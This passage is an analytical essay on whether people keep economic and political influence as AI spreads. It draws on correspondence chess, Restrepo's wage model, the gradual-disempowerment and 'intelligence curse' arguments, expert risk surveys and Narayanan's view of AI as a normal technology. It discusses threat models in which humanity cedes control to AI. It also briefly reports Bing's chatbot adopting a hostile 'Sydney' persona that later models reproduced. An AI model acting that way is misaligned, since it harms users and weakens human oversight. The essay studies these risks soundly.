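People kept a role for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use computers. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, denied that he owed the title to better machines. Edwards (2023) wrote in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* that the new ideas and long manoeuvres in his recent games were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thought computers were weak at long-term planning in positions where the pawns are locked together.

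His example was a game against Sergey Osipov, in which he wanted to lure a black pawn forward so that he could attack on the other side of the board. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn to the next square he needed. The rest of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. He tried a different plan, and the game still ended in a draw.

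Edwards's title is weaker evidence than it seems. He won two games and drew 14, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). One opponent lost because of what must have been a mistake in entering a move, and the other appears to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from games like these, the final had only one decisive result in about 120 games, and Edwards didn't play in that game.

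Edwards himself was less hopeful in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In 2017 he could still win by out-researching his opponents. He beat the Russian correspondence champion that year with a twelfth move he had prepared before the game, which people and computers had overlooked because it seems at first to lose a piece. Chess programs built on neural networks later found serious errors in almost all his old games. He wrote that the main hope left to people might be slow manoeuvring of the kind he had tried against Osipov. He called correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine, and expected accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade.

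Since then, wins have almost disappeared at the top level. The next world championship final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, and all ten wins came after one of the players died suddenly, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). Ten people shared the title. The next year's report (Tani, 2026) records that by August 2026 the players in the following final had finished 54 per cent of their games, all of them draws.

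People disagree about whether the players still contribute anything. The person who opened the discussion in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* thought they do, by telling the computer which openings to analyse in depth, since it can't examine them all. Another participant, RomanS, argued that any sequence of moves a superhuman program would never consider must be worse than those it would. Yair Halberstadt replied that Edwards's game against Osipov was close to a stalemate, in which a program that couldn't look 30 moves ahead would have drifted without a plan. Under *Cyborg Periods*, the person who proposed the budget test guessed that a million dollars' worth of extra hardware would help a team more than its human member does, which would put chess in the AI period.

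The finals can't settle this, because every entrant is a person with a computer. A participant called SimonM suggested a good test, in which Edwards, with his usual equipment, would play an ordinary program operated by a novice. Draws alone would not prove that Edwards adds nothing, because he might be preventing losses that an unaided program would suffer. But the finals do show that skill no longer gives one player an advantage over another at this level, since they all have programs good enough to hold a draw. The players therefore have almost no power relative to each other, even if they still have some in absolute terms.

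Humans went on contributing longest in the games that gave players the most time, as the insurer's case would suggest. Consulting a person uses up time the computer could spend calculating, which matters in a game that takes an hour or two but hardly matters in one that takes two years. Chess favours AI in other ways, because the rules are fixed and the goal is clear, so nobody has to decide what counts as a good result. People also still play correspondence chess. Tani reports that entries for the preliminary round of the championship rose by almost 23 per cent in 2026.

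### Restrepo's model of the economy

Chess players can keep playing for pleasure after computers surpass them, but workers also need someone to pay them. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what would happen to pay if AI could do all work. He assumes that people develop AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute, including physical work done by machines. Some tasks may remain too expensive to automate. He also assumes that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing without end.

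He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand for the economy to keep growing, and becomes enormously expensive if it doesn't. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. "Bottleneck" here refers to the growth of the whole economy, unlike the assessor's hour, which was a bottleneck in a single job. *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming disproportionately expensive. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, judicial work and academic economics may be supplementary.

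Restrepo's first result is that compute eventually takes on all bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced energy. If the energy supply stayed fixed while compute kept expanding the rest of the economy, extra energy would become increasingly valuable, until it was worth using compute to produce it.

A small invented economy illustrates the effect on wages. It has 100 workers and two kinds of bottleneck work, routine and skilled. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of routine and skilled work. A worker can do one unit of either. A computer needs one unit of compute to do a unit of routine work. It can't do skilled work until AGI arrives, and then each unit takes four units of compute. Workers earn what one more worker would add to output, as Restrepo also assumes.

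| Stage | Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Computers do routine work only | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| AGI arrives | 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| AGI with 100 times the compute | 1,000,000 | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

Without computers, half the workers do routine work and half do skilled work, and output is √(50 × 50) = 50. Once computers do the routine work, all 100 people do skilled work and output is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. Because compute and labour are multiplied together, more of either makes the other more valuable. Four times the compute would double both output and wages. This is the world Zuckerberg describes, in which better machines make each person more productive.

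AGI changes the multiplication into an addition. Each worker who does skilled work now saves four units of compute, so 100 workers are worth 400 units, and the economy has the equivalent of 10,400. It does best to spend half on each kind of work, which gives 5,200 units of routine work and 1,300 of skilled work. Output is √(5,200 × 1,300) = 2,600. For any larger amount of compute the same reasoning gives:

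output = ¼ × (compute + 4 × workers)

Adding compute still raises output, but it no longer raises what each worker adds, which stays at ¼ × 4 = 1. No employer will pay a worker more than that, because four units of compute would do the same work for the same price. Restrepo proves that output takes this additive form in any economy where all work is bottleneck work and doubling all the inputs doubles the output (constant returns to scale).

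The cap also applies to people who do supplementary work. If a waiter's wage rose above the cost of the compute needed to replace him, restaurants would replace him. Restrepo expects that people could keep doing much of this work, and that it could offer them familiar and meaningful jobs. But they would keep it because it is too cheap to be worth automating, so it can't provide rising pay.

With wages capped and output still growing, the labour share (the part of national income that people receive for their work) tends to zero. Restrepo shows that this share can't exceed human capacity as a fraction of all computing capacity, human and machine together. If replacing one person takes 10^17 operations a second, which is within the range of estimates he cites for the human brain, then eight billion people are worth 8 × 10^26 operations a second. When machines reach the same total, people make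 up half of all capacity. After just over ten more doublings, machines reach 10^30 operations a second and people make up 0.08 per cent.

By the same measure, people still make up almost all capacity today, since Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second. The cap may still be close, because a machine can do someone's job without matching everything their brain does, just as a calculator can do arithmetic. If replacing a typical worker took 10^14 operations a second, machines would match people's capacity with a thousandth of the compute, and the wages they allowed would be correspondingly lower.

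Restrepo accepts part of the argument from comparative advantage, on which Zuckerberg's argument about scarce compute relies. He agrees that people like the bookkeeper can keep working, at wages above zero, because compute always has other uses. But he rejects the idea that people and AI would each specialise and leave the other's work alone. If people alone did some bottleneck work, its amount would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, so compute has to move into that work too. In the invented economy, AGI does 1,200 of the 1,300 units of skilled work and people do the other 100. The price of compute then determines the bookkeeper's salary, much as a country far larger than its trading partner may, in trade theory, produce both goods and so determine their relative price.

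Restrepo nevertheless concludes that average wages end up higher than before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced everything the old way, they would make as much as they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy would gain by moving them, and a competitive economy would already have done so. Total wages outside the zone must therefore be at least as high as they were before AGI. This guarantee applies to workers as a group, so people with a particular skill can still lose.

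The comparison is with an economy that has no compute. In the table, the wage after AGI is 1, which is twice the 0.5 people earned without compute but only a fifth of the 5 they earned just before AGI arrived. Their pay was high then because only people could do the skilled work, like the assessor who had to review everything, and AGI ends that scarcity.

How painful the change is depends on whether compute or know-how limits automation. In the invented economy, wages fall from 5 to 1 because the know-how for AGI came late, when compute was already plentiful. If the know-how had existed from the beginning and only compute had been scarce, firms would have started to automate skilled work once compute reached 400, and wages would have climbed to 1 and stayed there. Restrepo finds more generally that the transition is gradual and total wages rise throughout if compute is the constraint, but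 that some workers enjoy large temporary premiums and then suffer sudden losses if know-how is the constraint.

Restrepo's title refers to a different kind of loss. He writes that people used to know that others would miss their work, and that after AGI "we would not be missed". If half the workers in the invented economy stopped working, output would fall by 29 per cent before AGI but by 0.02 per cent in the last row of the table.

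### Objections to the model

Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025), who discussed Restrepo's paper at the conference for which he wrote it, doubt in *Discussion* that compute can replace people in everything. They point out that sport is valuable because human beings struggle and achieve something, so it's hard to say what an AI equivalent of an athlete's work would be. Restrepo anticipates the point by asking whether an anxious patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. His example is persuasive about services that people buy for their results, such as medical treatment, but much less so about a football match.

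Thompson and colleagues accept that the economy could grow without limit even if AI never replaced athletes. But wages depend heavily on how people spend their growing incomes. If people always spent a tenth of their income on things they want only from other people, workers would receive that tenth however rich the economy became, and the labour share would settle near 10 per cent instead of falling to zero. The discussants cite evidence that people spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer, which conflicts with Restrepo's assumption of constant returns. They add that once people have met their basic needs, they may want work for its own sake, as a way to create and learn.

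The discussants also object that some scarce inputs, such as rare earth minerals, can't easily be made from labour or compute. A shortage of minerals might slow the growth of output, but it would not restore the labour share, since the extra income would go to whoever owns the mines. It would also weaken the guarantee about wages, as Restrepo acknowledges. Workers in the zone without AGI would have to outbid the AI economy for the minerals and land they need.

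The drop from 5 to 1 in the invented economy illustrates a point that Thompson and colleagues make about workers' gains. Restrepo compares full automation with none, they say, but people today live with partial automation, and it is unclear whether moving from there to full automation would benefit them. They note that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

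The discussants' remaining doubts are about how soon this could happen. Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, but much of its past growth came from cheaper chips, and the annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. Better algorithms can make up for some of that slowdown, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Even so, AI may be able to do a job long before it can do it cheaply. The discussants cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers could already perform, such as inspecting goods, which found that it would remain cheaper for employers to use people for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

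A long delay would give people more time to earn the high wages in the table's second row, and governments time to decide who should own the compute. Restrepo suggests that governments could redistribute the earnings from compute through a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource like land. Thompson and his co-authors are less sure that governments would still have these choices. If the owners of AI systems became rich enough to dominate politics, workers might not receive even the value of the compute they save.

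## The case that people who are no longer needed lose their influence

People can have influence even if they earn little or nothing from work. Pensioners do hardly any paid work, yet few governments dare to cut their pensions. So even if AI did everything that matters to the economy, as in Restrepo's model, people wouldn't necessarily lose their influence. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because none of them could function without people, and that this protection will weaken as AI replaces people.

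The paper describes two ways in which people keep institutions serving their interests. They exert explicit influence when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have implicit influence, which works even when nobody sets out to use it. For example, a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whether or not it cares about them. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because people in every society so far have had it.

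Even governments that have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocides needed people to carry out their orders and grow their food. This dependence gave people some influence, and tended to bring down regimes that failed to meet basic needs.

### What protects people now

When a nurse buys a coffee on her way to work, farmers, lorry drivers and a barista have helped to provide it, mostly for their own benefit, because she can pay. She can pay because a hospital needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and that about 60 per cent of the country's output has gone to workers for over a century. Firms therefore cater to ordinary people without being told to.

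If AI replaces nurses, drivers and baristas, the money that paid their wages will go to whoever owns or controls the machines, and firms will produce what those owners and controllers want to buy. People would also lose some of the influence they exert deliberately. A company with a bad reputation may struggle to hire staff today because people don't want to work there, but it could use AI workers instead.

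States depend on people to serve as soldiers and police, as well as to pay taxes. A general who orders his troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse, particularly if their relatives are in it. Autonomous weapons would remove that possibility, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how the change from bronze to iron weapons increased the number of people rulers needed. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have weapons made of it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, so mass armies replaced the charioteers, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. An army of drones could reverse that change, since a few people could command it.

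Culture needs people to pass it on. A recipe spreads because people enjoy the dish, whereas a belief that ruined everyone who held it would usually disappear along with them. This has limited the damage harmful ideas can do, though some have lasted for centuries. That limit might disappear if AI systems could pass ideas to one another regardless of how those ideas affected people.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it is weak evidence for an independent machine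 culture. But it lasted partly because AI models reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits anyone.

### How one loss leads to others

These institutions might correct one another. If AI takes people's jobs, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state just as the state has less reason to serve people. The government used to need the nurse's taxes, but now she depends on its payments and it needs very little from her. A minister who wanted to silence her could threaten to stop the payments.

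Losses of influence also spread, because those who have influence in one area can use it to gain influence in another. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape the law and public attitudes. Companies that gain from replacing workers could likewise lobby against limits on automation and advertise its benefits. If they succeed, more firms automate and the companies can afford more lobbying, while the workers who might have opposed them have less money and can no longer threaten to strike. People who rely on AI for news and companionship may also find it harder to organise. The government could regulate what AI tells them, but that would give it more control over what citizens hear about the government.

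This can happen without anyone planning it, and someone who sees it coming may be unable to stop it alone. A haulage firm that keeps its human dispatchers on principle will lose customers to a rival whose AI dispatchers are faster and cheaper. The law adds to the pressure, because employers must pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human staff but have few similar costs for AI.

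Even the expectation of automation can push people out of work. A student who thinks AI will soon do most translation won't train as a translator, and agencies won't pay to train her. Good translators then become scarce, which gives the agencies a reason to switch to AI before it is as good as the translators were.

Countries compete too. Suppose two countries have equally large economies. One requires human approval for important decisions and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other leaves them to AI and grows by 4 per cent. After 35 years the cautious country's economy has doubled, so its people can afford more than ever. But the other economy has almost quadrupled, and the cautious country's share of their combined output has fallen from a half to a third. The cautious country will have increasing difficulty matching its rival's army or influencing the terms of trade.

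Kulveit and colleagues therefore fear that the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. They propose limits on AI's role, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and it will achieve little unless many countries adopt it.

People could lose their influence permanently if the state no longer needed them. In the past, a regime that ruined its people risked running out of taxes, soldiers and willing officials. A state with an AI economy and an AI army could neglect its people indefinitely. Long before that point, it might become very difficult to stop relying on AI, because staff forget how to run a power grid without it, laws become too complex for anyone to follow unaided, and no country wants to give up the technology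 while its rivals keep it.

Kulveit and colleagues do not say where the point of no return lies and list it among the questions that need research. They call the risk substantial but don't estimate its size. They make a good case that competition pushes institutions towards needing people less, but it is much less clear whether that pressure would overcome law, habit and public opposition.

### The comparison with oil

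Drago and Laine draw on the example of *rentier states*, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from their people's work. The government of such a state can become rich while most of its citizens stay poor and uneducated. These countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine call the AI version the *intelligence curse*. Governments would get their income from taxes on AI companies, and companies would get theirs from the output of AI systems, so neither would gain much by investing in people.

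According to this argument, powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisation's hold on power. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on a region's schools, and the pupils' higher earnings later bring in $150 million in extra tax. Even a government that cares only about money will pay for the schools. If AI then does most of the work, and schooling adds only $20 million in tax, the schools cost the government $80 million more than they bring in. It will keep them open only if closing them would harm it by more than $80 million in some other way, for example by losing it an election.

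Drago and Laine make the same argument against the claim that some jobs are safe because customers will always want a human. Parents may well keep wanting human teachers for their children, but the government would have less reason to pay those teachers, and parents without wages couldn't pay them.

The record of oil and mining states only partly supports this argument. By Drago and Laine's own figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining. Norway has saved over $300,000 per citizen in a national fund and ranks near the top of the world for human development. In Congo, nearly three quarters of the population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The two countries depend on resources to almost the same degree but have had very different results, so other things must matter a great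 deal.

Democracy seems to be one of them. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable and mostly honest officials, when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for today's established democracies, which would be in a position more like Norway's than Congo's when AI income arrived.

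Fear of revolt can also lead rulers to provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand. Research by Eibl and Hertog, which Drago and Laine cite, suggests that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states.

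In both comparisons, the people who did well had some power over their rulers that didn't depend on their economic value. Drago and Laine reply that AI could weaken that power too, since surveillance would expose most threats early and cheap drones could defeat an uprising. They also expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army.

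Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large oil windfall, but not what would happen if people's work became worthless to the state. About 70 per cent of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians do the state's work, so their government has always needed them. No democracy has yet had an economy and an army that need almost nobody.

Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about how likely it is. Drago and Laine say the intelligence curse will happen if nobody acts. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, as an unlikely extreme. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), he writes that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

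### Ownership, votes and obedient AI

People who lose their wages could still own shares in the companies that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people might stay comfortable but not be in charge. They cite Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

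The comparison is less worrying for modern investors than for people who own a single kind of asset. An aristocrat could have sold some fields and bought railway shares, and today one fund can hold a small part of almost every large company. Someone who invested in such a fund would grow richer with the AI economy, although she would have little say in what the companies did. But ownership can protect only people who own something, and the richest 1 per cent already hold about 36 per cent of the world's wealth, according to the World Inequality Database. Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their rights. If the state no longer had a reason to protect small shareholders, their shares could become worthless to them, however well the companies did.

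The argument from ownership depends on people keeping control of the state, which in a democracy they do by voting. Pensioners' votes seem to protect them even though nobody needs their work, but their society still depends on workers, many of whom have parents on a pension and expect to draw one themselves. Pensions might not be as safe if everybody lived on state payments and the government got its money from somewhere other than workers.

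Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says, and other AI systems would then carry out the new laws. A government that needed little from its citizens would also lose less by restricting their rights. While governments still need them, voters could demand shares in AI companies or a law that keeps people in command of the army. But they would have to act before most of them had lost anything, and the strictest laws would put a country at a disadvantage against its competitors.

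Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even if each AI system does what its user asks. Suppose a town has 1,000 shops, and each pays its staff a total of $300,000 a year. The staff are the shops' only customers, and they spend their wages evenly across the shops. If one owner tells her AI agent to replace her staff, she saves $300,000, minus the cost of the AI, and loses only the $300 they spent in her shop. If all the owners do the same, each loses $300,000 in sales.

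Every owner is worse off than before, even though every agent has obeyed. In a real economy the owners would spend some of what they saved, so trade wouldn't disappear, but a larger share of it would serve owners instead of workers.

Obedience can also remove a safeguard, because a soldier can protect people by refusing to fire on a crowd. A LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* describes states that fight one another with increasingly dangerous AI while "feeling little need to care for collateral damage to humans". Those AI systems could obey their governments perfectly.

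Still, obedient AI could make it much easier for people to act together. If the shop owners' agents could negotiate and enforce an agreement to keep some of the staff, all the owners would gain. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people faithfully and keep up with faster competitors. But they also argue that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

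### When the same changes empower people

The July 2026 LessWrong essay on human empowerment in an AI society accepts much of this argument but denies that the underlying processes are harmful in themselves. It discusses seven: competition, standardisation, centralisation, automation, growth in scale, growth in speed, and choosing what is best for now. Each trades some of people's influence for something else they value, such as efficiency. Standard procedures, for example, may prevent a nurse from using her judgement but also guarantee every patient a minimum of care.

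According to the essay, such processes disempower people only under bad conditions, and it names six. They are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a city lets an AI system decide who gets public housing. Tenants could lose influence under any of these conditions:

- *Irreversibility*: the city can't go back to the old way, because the staff who knew how to do the job have left.
- *Control by others*: someone can use the system to manipulate or exploit the tenants.
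- *Power asymmetry and inequality*: tenants lack the money or connections to challenge a decision.
- *Principal-agent problems*: the system, or the company that supplies it, has different aims from the people it is supposed to serve.
- *Lack of human involvement*: nobody can step in when a family's situation doesn't fit the rules.
- *Illegibility*: the system is too fast, large or complex for people to understand.

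If the city avoided all six, the tenants might get homes sooner and have as much say as before. The list is therefore useful for deciding what to protect. The city could keep some trained staff, publish the rules and let a person hear appeals.

The essay's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is smaller than it looks, though, because they argue that competition will bring about several of these conditions, particularly the lack of human involvement. That condition is also so close to disempowerment that it does little to explain it. The essay acknowledges that the links between processes and conditions rest largely on intuition, and that nobody has tested the framework in detail on past changes in society.

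The disagreement about competition is more substantial. The essay suggests that democracy may have spread because states that gave people more power grew stronger, and that still better forms of government could succeed for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that empowered citizens made states stronger because the states needed their work. If AI did the work, empowering people would have to benefit a country in some other way, perhaps because they would notice mistakes that their rulers would rather hide.

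### What AI risk experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey that asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people handing key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce people's control over their lives. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 declared expertise in this one.

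For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the experts gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Only five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Loss of human agency was not among them, so its rating was between 5 and 10 per cent.

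It was also not among the five most severe risks if nobody takes further precautions, so its average severity was at most 3.44 out of 5. The concentration of power among those who control AI was among those five, and the experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 11 per cent with precautions. So they were more worried that a few people would gain too much power than that people in general would give up power to AI.

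These are opinions, and the participants did not all have the same danger in mind. One put the chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency at 10 per cent, or 5 per cent with precautions, citing gradual disempowerment as a reason. Another considered suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do.

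MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, adds that safeguards on AI models alone may not solve problems caused by competition or the replacement of workers. It suggests that governments may also need competition policy and labour protections.

A five-year forecast may miss most of a gradual process. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have found it easier to imagine a catastrophe from weapons than from slow social change. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, almost entirely after the period the forecast covered.

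## The case that people keep an essential part because change is slow

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects change to be slower than that and easier to steer. He thinks AI will transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades, while people's work moves towards directing and checking machines. He and Sayash Kapoor first made the case in April 2025, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society much as electricity did, and that governments and firms should treat it like other powerful technologies. They don't mean that its effects will be small or predictable.

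In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) applied this view to the AI researchers in his audience. He believes AI can greatly amplify what people do, but unlike Zuckerberg, he doesn't think they will gain much just by receiving a powerful agent. He calls what AI can do alone the floor, and what a person can do with its help the ceiling. He thinks the ceiling rises only if people work at it, so he spends about ten hours a week learning new methods and subjects.

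### Why adoption lags behind ability

Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers discover a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. A better language model speeds up the first stage but does much less for the last. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to electrify. Owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large savings came only after engineers had redesigned the whole layout of the building and managers had reorganised the work.

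A company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, how much and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank cite 2024 data in which about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are too old to describe AI use today, but they show that people can have access to a capability for a long time without changing how they work.

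The most common concern about AI agents is reliability, so Narayanan's team measured it separately from ability. They counted an agent as reliable if it gave consistent results, coped with small changes in its surroundings, recognised its own failures and failed in ways that people could repair. Over about two years, models from three leading companies became far more accurate, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

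Consistency matters because a firm can't tell from accuracy alone what it can safely delegate. Two agents might each process 70 out of 100 invoices correctly. If one always succeeds with domestic invoices and always fails with foreign ones, the firm can hand over the domestic ones. If the other's 30 failures could be any of the invoices, someone has to check all 100. Both agents would get the same score on the benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined.

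However, slow adaptation by existing organisations may not protect their workers, because new firms have no old procedures to redesign. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of highly automated "dark warehouses", which engineers design from the start for machines to run. If firms like these can undercut older ones, an industry could change as fast as its customers switch suppliers. The stronger barriers are those that new firms also face, such as licensing rules, unreliable AI agents and knowledge that professionals have never written down.

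### From doing the work to steering it

Software engineering is Narayanan's main example of where people would remain. He divides it into deciding what to build, executing the plan by writing and debugging code, and delivering a product that its makers can answer for, which includes testing and maintaining it. Execution was perhaps a third of the work to begin with, so by Amdahl's law, even agents that did it instantly would only cut a 30-hour project to 20 hours. He thinks the other two parts may be growing as AI speeds up the coding.

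He compares knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine lifts the load. Rowers used to both move a boat and steer it. After engines replaced rowing, ships needed specialists to decide where to go and how to get there. In AI research, he sees effort shifting from building systems to evaluating them, because every new ability needs testing in law, journalism and any other field that might use it.

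This argument needs a reason why AI won't also learn to steer. Narayanan's reason is that AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can verify, and nobody has a clear test for creativity or judgement. A reason that depends less on skill, from *The task is not the job*, is that organisations also allocate authority and settle conflicts. When two departments want the same money, a manager can settle the dispute because both accept her right to decide. *What will remain for people to do* adds "moral limits", tasks where people believe a human should exercise moral judgement. Criminal sentencing might be one. People could keep these roles even if AI made better decisions, but only as long as they still wanted a human to decide.

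### Why no laboratory milestone would end human work

Several AI companies are racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better successors. Many people in the field expect this to lead almost automatically to AI as capable as people and then to superintelligence. Narayanan treats self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic transformation, and superintelligence as separate kinds of progress, and argues that none of them implies any of the others.

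An AI might improve its own speed and efficiency without becoming creative. Even if models stopped improving, the economy could change profoundly as people gradually made them reliable, connected them to existing systems and revised regulations, a process that Narayanan thinks might take a couple of decades. Superintelligence would still face limits outside the laboratory. New medical treatments need clinical trials that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. Narayanan concludes that nothing a company does in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

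The clinical trials support a weaker conclusion than he needs, because only some of the things that slow AI down are steps that need people. Trials take years partly because bodies take time to respond to a drug, and that delay doesn't create work for anyone. If AI designed the trial, recruited the patients and analysed the results, the cure would still arrive slowly, with hardly any human work involved.

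Narayanan calls the future he hopes for "co-superintelligence". He argues that what people can do depends mostly on their learning and tools, not their biology, so people today would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient world. AI is another tool, so improving it can improve people's abilities too. He pictures a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone, and he thinks people can win it. Weston and Foerster, two Meta researchers, had earlier used the term for a narrower aim in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They want developers to build AI that is good at doing AI research with people, so that both improve together.

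In chess, people working with AI no longer seem to beat AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as unusual because massive computation gives machines a decisive advantage. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because they can be tested.

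Keeping people essential is also a political task. Narayanan thinks it would be catastrophic for dignity and democracy if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, even if the systems were aligned, and he wants policies to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same future but are less confident that such policies would survive competition between firms and between countries.

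### When one bad step spoils the whole product

Even if people keep some tasks, those tasks might not pay well. The best economic reason to think they would comes from the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If one bad step can ruin a product, then improving any step makes it more valuable to do the others well. The economist David Autor applied this to automation in a 2015 passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He argued that when machines make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps gain value.

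Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands one step to a machine has more time for the rest. They call this the focus mechanism. For example, an architect who prepares plans for house extensions measures the site, designs the extension, checks it against the building rules and draws the plans. Each hour she spends on a step adds half a point to its quality score, so in an eight-hour day she can spend two hours on each step and bring every score to 1. The value of the plans is the four scores multiplied together, so it is also 1, and a zero on any step would make the plans worthless.

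Now software takes over the measuring but does it only half as well. The architect has 2 hours 40 minutes for each of the other three steps, and the plans are worth 0.5 × (4/3)³, or about 1.2. They are better even though the software measures less well than she did, because she does the other steps more carefully.

In the table below, AI can do any of the steps equally well, and the firm gives it whatever number of steps produces the best plans. The table leaves out the cost of the AI.

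| AI's score on each step | Steps the architect does | Value with the architect | Value with AI alone | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.9 | 1 | 237 | 231 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 or 1 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

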